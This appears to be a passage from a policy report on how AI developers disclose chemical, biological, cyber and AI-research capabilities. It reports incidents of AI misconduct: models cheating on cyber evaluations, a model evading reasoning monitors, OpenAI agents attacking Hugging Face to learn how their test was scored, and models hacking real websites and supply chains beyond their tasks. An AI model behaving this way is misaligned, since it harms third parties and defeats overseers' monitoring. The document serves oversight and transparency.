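In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting these tests after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 items, some of which are alternatives, and covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The table lists the items, grouping closely related ones.

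| What the developer should state | Why it matters to a reader |
|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | |
| The capability and threat model behind the test | A virology score means little unless the reader knows which step towards harm it represents |
| Results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out | Without them, a developer can call any score safe |
| A sample question and answer | One example conveys difficulty better than a description |
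| **Construction and scoring** | |
| Number of questions | On a short test, a few lucky answers change the score |
| Type of question and scoring method | Picking one correct answer is easier than finding all of them |
| Who wrote the marking criteria and how they checked them | A faulty answer key can make a capable model look weak |
| For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed | If experts disagree about good answers, small differences in score mean nothing |
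| For automated graders: the model, the process and any comparison with other graders | A grading model can make the same mistakes as the model under test |
| **Elicitation** | |
| Exact model version | The version on sale may be stronger than the one in the test |
| Safeguards active during the test, and how testers adapted to them | A model that refuses to answer can look ignorant |
| Techniques for bringing out the model's ability | A low score may reflect low effort |
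| **Performance** | |
| Average and best scores | An attacker can try many times and keep the best answer |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | The gap between two models may be luck |
| Results under other conditions | Extra tools or different prompts may change the conclusion |
| **Comparison** | |
| For a human baseline: who took part, how they scored, how their test differed and how testers got their best work | "Better than experts" depends on the experts and how hard they tried |
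| Without a human baseline: the reason, and another comparison | A score on its own has no scale |
| **Interpretation** | |
| Overall conclusion and the evidence for it | The reader can check whether one follows from the other |
| What would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer fixed this in advance | A developer can't then move the line after seeing the score |
| Predictions of near-term performance | Defenders get time to prepare |
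| Time allowed for interpreting results before release | A rushed team misses things |
| Notable disagreements about the results | A split among experts is a warning that the summary may be too confident |

McCaslin and colleagues set out to improve reporting rather than testing. A developer could satisfy every item and still have run a poor test, but readers could then see that it was poor.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each item separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. McCaslin and Righetti were grading companies against a standard they had helped write. The three analysts also picked reports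 that were more detailed than most, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

Sixteen of 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No single report came close to meeting 16. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly on one laboratory test but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All three left out sample questions, full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong.

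The omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took the harder version of the test. Even so, a health ministry can learn far more from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier Gemini models.

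Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and published no example, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

Anthropic's 2026 reports are better in places. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with specialists in the American labour market at predicting what a biological sequence does. The model's average beat their 75th percentile but did not consistently match their 90th. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated that its tests used the final version of the model with safeguards on, except where noted, which answers two of the items on elicitation. The reports still seem weak at stating in advance what would prove a conclusion wrong. thezvi thinks that the evidence in the Mythos 5 card showed considerable uplift and that Anthropic partly responded by changing its criteria after the fact, though it also put strict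 filters on everything biological.

The Opus 5 card also gives reasons to report less. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which is sensible if a stronger model has recently been through one. It may also give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold once the necessary safeguards are in place. This is harder to defend, because the answer still matters to a government that wants to know how soon a model without safeguards will have the same ability, even if it no longer matters much to Anthropic's release decision.

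### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give weapon-makers enough help to require those protections. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate other software. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

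This is precautionary classification, in which the developer adds safeguards unless the evidence shows that they are unnecessary. The invented example earlier supports this approach, because an alarm that was wrong three times out of four was still worth acting on. The approach mostly burdens legitimate scientists whose questions the filters block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter can't easily distinguish such research from an attempt to cause harm, and a skilled attacker will try to look like a researcher.

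Classifying a model as a precaution can also hide how capable its developer thinks it is. "Treated as High" may describe a model that almost certainly falls short of the threshold or one that almost certainly exceeds it. Developers should publish their estimate of a model's ability separately from their decision about safeguards, so that people deciding whether to pay for other defences know which kind of model they face.

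Anthropic's two levels are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. At CB-2, a model would "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic has treated its strongest recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it can't be fully confident that Opus 5 passes the threshold. It judged, again with uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives "limited" help to people who couldn't otherwise make weapons.

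Anthropic's models have become much harder to judge against CB-2. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. In June, in its card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, it judged that the new model also fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on some automated tests, and Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger.

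According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had meanwhile narrowed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel weapons to AI that can replace scarce experts. Under the old wording, the company's statement about Mythos 5 reads very much like a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. thezvi thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

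The change may be justified, since a threshold that any useful biology assistant would cross is not much help in deciding what to do. But a developer that changes a threshold should publish the latest model's result against both versions.

Anthropic published estimates of the danger from novel weapons in its August *Risk Report*. According to thezvi, the company put the chance that any one threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to ten such actors.

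thezvi thinks that several of these figures are too low, particularly the chance of use, which includes accidental release. He can say exactly where he disagrees because Anthropic published the steps. A bare rating of "low" would have given him much less to argue with.

### How much detail helps an attacker?

A report on biological capabilities can be an information hazard if it reveals a useful method or a weakness in a particular model. It can also create an attention hazard by alerting someone to a possibility they had not considered. But publishing test methods lets outside scientists find mistakes in the tests, and publication can help governments avoid both too much caution and too little.

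The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, proposed a compromise in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information by audience.

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models, sample tasks, main findings and limitations, with full methods and results for public benchmarks |
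| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

These recommendations are general, and who should see many of the items depends on the result. For example, if a test reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit, the Forum would withhold that finding until the developer has fixed the weakness or a set period, such as twelve months, has passed.

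There is a strong case for secrecy about chemical and biological capabilities. Details of how to make a particular model produce dangerous instructions are immediately useful to an attacker and almost useless to a voter. The same is true of a full threat model, which may amount to a list of promising ways to obtain a weapon.

The security argument for withholding information is much weaker for most of what Reed and colleagues found missing. Before any of the three reports came out, the Forum had recommended publishing one sample question from each benchmark, with details such as the name of the virus removed. None of the reports included a sample question. Security concerns also can't explain why a report omits the number of questions or the score that would have changed the developer's mind, since neither helps anybody make a weapon.

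Whether to publish elicitation techniques is a closer call. A list of the prompts and tools that made a model most dangerous could help attackers, but without some description of them, readers can't judge how much a low score means. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish these techniques, though there was no consensus. The Forum suggests that developers instead publish the hours they spent on elicitation or their general approach, which would give readers most of what they need.

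Another problem arises when the amount a developer discloses depends on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This makes sense for each report on its own, but the public then learns least about the most dangerous models. Readers may also come to treat a short report as a sign of danger, and withholding the details would then no longer conceal the result.

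A developer can reduce this problem by deciding before the test which items it will publish whatever happens. These should include an outline of the method, the scores against a human baseline, the conclusion and its confidence in that conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The public doesn't see the evidence but learns that someone outside the company has examined it.

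Publishing methods and conclusions without dangerous content is the better default, with exceptions for unrepaired weaknesses and for findings that would point to a specific new threat. Attackers who read even a general conclusion learn that a model may be worth trying, but they can try a model on public sale without reading its system card, and most of the people who need the warning can't run the tests themselves.

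The Forum's tiers also let developers leave private benchmarks out of public reports either because they are hazardous or because they are proprietary. Readers can't tell which if the report doesn't say. Developers should give the reason for each redaction, as California's transparency law already requires where security permits.

### Eleven months without filters

Safeguards matter because people do try to misuse models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) listed biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company had disrupted since December. A news story carried by WDBO (2026), a Florida radio station, described one case in which someone asked for help making a virus more harmful. None of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

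Anthropic's main protection against such requests is a set of classifiers, automatic filters that check conversations and block dangerous ones. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access, The Next Web reports, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

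The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic received a warning when a conversation should have triggered the filter. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers in the CB-1 threat model. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

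After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

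That conclusion is plausible, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and reading the flagged ones can't reveal that.

The gap was open when Anthropic published its February report, which rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised that rating to low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it hasn't found. In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. An outsider's tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and it closed the route the same day.

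No capability test could have revealed either failure. A perfect score under McCaslin and colleagues' standard would not have helped either, because the standard covers the safeguards active during a test and not those protecting the model in use. Developers should also publish what share of their traffic the filters cover, which users are exempt and who vets them, how often testers get past the filters, and how long any failure lasted. A reader of the February report could have asked about the contractors if Anthropic had listed every route to its models, including those it thought harmless.

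Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. When the report came out in August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not asked for one.

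## What should developers publish about cyber capabilities?

Testers can measure cyber capabilities more directly than biological ones, because a model can attack a practice network without hurting anyone, as long as the network is sealed off. Developers can therefore publish results from actual attacks rather than from quizzes and stand-in experiments. These results are easy to misread, though, because a model's score depends heavily on how many tries it gets, how long it may work, and whether anyone is defending the network.

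### From single exercises to whole networks

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, sorts its exercises by difficulty. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert ones typically require more than ten years of human experience. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's new model succeeded on them 73% of the time a year later.

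Other tests use flaws in real software. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit to take advantage of it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats these as separate abilities, and most benchmarks measure only exploitation. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model descriptions of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how much control the model gains. Epoch AI found no test of discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models. The evidence on discovery therefore comes mostly from counts of new flaws found in real programs, which also depend on how much someone spends on searching.

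A cyber range, a simulated network that the model must take over from start to finish, is the test closest to a real attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

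### Attempts, budgets and defenders

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. Its average score is 10%, but the chance that at least one of 16 tries succeeds is about 81%. AISI publishes averages for its ranges, while OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts works. Both methods are honest. The higher figure fits an attacker who can start again unnoticed, while the lower fits one whose first failure raises the alarm. If a report omits the number of attempts, readers can't tell which figure it gives.

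Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and luck alone could explain the difference between three successes and six. The newer Mythos Preview was probably stronger, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but the two scores on The Last Ones don't prove it.

A report should also state the model's working budget, which testers usually measure in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. AISI stopped each range attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. Many criminals could afford far more, so AISI's results probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

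Task length gives readers a sense of how capable a model is. AISI estimates the longest tasks, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend. But AISI had only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The test could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability, and developers should report when this happens.

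Above all, developers should report what defences the model faced in testing. AISI's ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

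Safeguards and tools also matter, and developers should publish scores both with and without safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off to learn what the models can do. OpenAI points out that these conditions don't reflect ordinary use of its models. Scores without filters help readers judge the risk from a stolen model or a future competitor with weaker protections, while scores with filters help them judge the risk from today's customers.

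Finally, a model may cheat. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Developers should therefore state whether anyone read the records of successful attempts to check how the model succeeded.

### The Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already repaired. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

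Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 others also received access. Anthropic chose organisations that build or maintain critical software, because fixing their code protects everyone who uses it. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared more large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks within the year. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it wanted defenders to start early.

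Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and calling a product dangerously good also advertises it. AISI's test gave the public a check that Anthropic didn't control. It confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones, but it didn't cover the claim about thousands of flaws.

Epoch AI examined that claim in June. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, so the estimate supports only that half of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI was less sure about the other half, finding flaws, because older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had spent as much money searching.

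### What people did about it

Some of the responses to the announcement are on public record, while others rest on the word of Anthropic or its partners.

| Response | Source | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tested the model, published its limits and advised organisations on basic security | AISI | Documented |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on finding flaws with AI | AISI | Documented, though by another part of the same government |
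| At 21 organisations, records of serious flaws rose 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May | Epoch AI | Documented, but the cause is uncertain |
| Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model | Anthropic | Claimed, with a specific product and number that Mozilla could dispute |
| Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws | Anthropic | Claimed, with most details still secret |
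| A partner bank stopped a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million | Anthropic | Claimed, and Anthropic doesn't name the bank |
| The US government worked with Anthropic before it widened access | Anthropic | Claimed |

Evidence is scarcest for banks. JPMorganChase was one of the partners, which shows that a large bank had access but not how it used that access. Evidence is also fairly scarce for governments outside Britain, although AISI mentions that April's advances led to international warnings.

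Anthropic gave the most detail about open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a scan of more than 1,000 projects in which Mythos Preview classified 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them.

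Many of these maintainers were still within the normal time for a fix, and Anthropic thinks it undercounted the fixes. But it also acknowledged that it was adding work for people who already had too much to do. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Even when a warning reaches the right people, it can achieve little until they have time to act on it.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, benefited much less from the model. It found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But other AI tools had already searched curl's code, so there may have been little left to find.

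It is hard to tell how much of the response the announcement caused. Partners had the model, and maintainers received private reports about their own code, so both could have acted without any public statement. Everyone else learned mainly that attacks were about to become cheaper. AISI advised them to install updates, control access and keep good logs. This was already sound advice before Mythos Preview existed, so the announcement mostly gave these organisations a reason to act on it sooner.

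### Why a capability is not like a software flaw

O'Brien and colleagues modelled their reporting scheme on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers before telling the public. According to Anthropic, the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The 45-day delay gives users time to install the update.

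In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview found. Each hash is a short code computed from the withheld description of a flaw. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the company had the same text in April. A hash can't show that a flaw is serious, so the public has to trust Anthropic on that until the details come out.

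The comparison doesn't hold for a model's general ability, because nobody can undo AI models' skill at hacking the way a maintainer can repair a flaw. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks cyber skills increasingly arise as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. Other developers will therefore probably reach the same level even if they never aim for it.

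OpenAI took only about three weeks to come close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10, the same as for the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considered the April version of Mythos Preview still clearly better at exploitation, but many of the early tests were too easy to show the difference.

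Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter even more for timing because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. If the shorter gap also held for Mythos Preview, a comparable open model would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

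Developers should therefore withhold the details of a flaw until maintainers have fixed it, but announce a major new capability promptly. Waiting 90 days to announce it would use up much of the four to seven months that defenders have to prepare. The announcement can leave out dangerous details, as AISI does with its high-risk tasks. In industry, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has experts review everything it publishes for information that could help attackers.

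### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

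On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Experts had tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, neither of which OpenAI named. In both cases, Astra found new flaws and combined them into a working attack. In another test, it used two previously unknown V8 flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers.

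Readers also need to know how old the test material is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in it were already public, so they may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws in a major browser engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that test, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology company noze. Memorization may explain part of the drop, though the newer flaws may simply have been harder. A 39% success rate on recent flaws is still alarming, and it is a better measure of the danger than the perfect score.

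The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. This complicates the verdict because OpenAI's threshold is about hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible if Irregular's targets had stronger protections, but readers can't tell unless both companies say what "hardened" means. A developer that uses such a word in a threshold should publish a list of the protections that count.

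OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get around refusals, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can stop suspicious activity, but it acknowledged in the system card that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to.

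The early warning was useful because it gave security teams almost four weeks' notice of the release. It also committed OpenAI to publishing a verdict. A company that waits until it is certain will usually publish on launch day, when the notice is least useful.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The public learned of it from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

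On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack during a test of their hacking skills. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scoring them. This changes what readers should worry about, because the first disclosure could have described an ordinary criminal attack, whereas the later reports describe models that went far beyond their task with no malicious user involved.

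On 1 September, OpenAI added that it had paused some of its training for two weeks to secure the systems it uses for that work. It also said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, but the agents weren't running behind those safeguards. As with Anthropic's contractors, the weak point was somewhere a report on the public product would not cover.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, with decoy targets that a model could break into instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the runs, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added detail to the system card about how this test related to Astra's training, and cautioned that seeing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable. AISI reported results on 28 September that justified this caution. In its simulations, Astra attacked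 the software supply chain (the shared components from which other programs are built) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The disclosure also helped another developer find a problem. According to thezvi, the events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its past tests, and it found three cases in which its models had hacked real websites.

### Should risk reports cover cyberattacks?

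Anthropic's August risk report has no chapter on cyberattacks by users, even though the company had built a $100 million programme around that danger four months earlier. thezvi finds the omission odd. As he understands it, Anthropic left cyberattacks out because it does not consider them catastrophic enough on their own to belong with biological weapons and AI systems that escape control. He sees the logic but thinks Anthropic has to deal with the risk anyway.

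The reason has some merit. A report about catastrophes becomes less useful if it covers every serious crime, and organisations can usually recover from a cyberattack in a way that victims of a pandemic can't. Anthropic also publishes cyber results in its system cards.

But Anthropic's own figures weaken the argument. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that cybercrime might already cost the world around $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by half, the extra harm would be about $250 billion a year, within the range Shevlane and colleagues counted as extreme. Anthropic also warned in April that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

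Without a cyber chapter, the risk report also lacks an overall assessment of the safeguards. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with weaker filters for those who qualify. System cards can show how well the models hack. A cyber chapter could add how many people have each level of access, how Anthropic checks them and how often someone has misused that access.

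## What should developers publish about AI systems speeding up AI research?

AISI could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview because it had access to the model and could run its own attacks. A claim that AI is speeding up AI research is harder to check because it concerns a whole company, not just a model. Checking it requires evidence about how staff use the models, how much computing power they have, and how much better each new model is than the last, and the developer holds nearly all of this evidence.

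The harm from AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, is also indirect, because the automation injures nobody by itself but brings other dangers closer. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automating research and development (R&D) compresses many years of progress into months. Suppose a hospital network needs two years to replace computers that attackers could break into. If AI progress doubles in speed and the repairs don't, then by the time the network finishes, attackers will have the models it expected them to have two years later.

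Outsiders may also learn of an acceleration only after it has happened. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but the report calls automated research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that warrants preparation now.

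### What each measure misses

Benchmarks of engineering or research problems are the easiest measure to publish. But strong models soon solve nearly all the problems, as happened with AISI's longest cyber tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies automate.

Unlike a low score on a biology test, a low score on a test of AI research ability is not very reassuring, because a model that can't complete a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time. The online essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes this argument. A company that wants to speed up its research can start with the parts that are easiest to automate.

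METR's time horizon, like AISI's measure, expresses task length in human time, but it uses a 50% success rate. It is easier to understand than a benchmark score, but it becomes very imprecise for the best models. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that, for about a third of the tasks from one major source, models could have found the solutions in their training data. It also objects to how researchers collected the human times. Even a perfect time horizon would measure what a model can do alone, not how much a company relies on the model.

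The share of code that AI writes has an advantage over any test because it is measured on real work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main software in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job.

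Developers can also ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees had voted with emoji reactions, and a person's sense of their own output is a poor guide to how fast the company is improving its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

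People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a controlled trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The result applies only to the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

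A controlled trial would be the best evidence if companies could still run one properly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls its own method unreliable. In a follow-up study, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. This left the tasks where AI helped least, so the measured speedup was probably too low. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

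The last measure is the overall speed of progress, meaning how quickly a developer's models improve now compared with before. It reflects every delay, including the waiting that staff surveys miss, and is the closest of these measures to the danger. But it doesn't show why progress sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence on three of four metrics that progress across the industry had sped up. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and researchers may have developed them without any help from AI.

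Outsiders also have only released models from which to calculate the overall speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR later arrived at 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

### What does a 26% share mean?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

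The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. A person had to intervene in over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In November, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

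Each company measured itself using its own definitions, so readers can't compare the two companies' figures. Anthropic's figures, which say that Claude writes most of the code and leads a quarter of the research, also seem hard to reconcile with its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its research significantly faster because of AI but didn't yet believe it was twice as fast.

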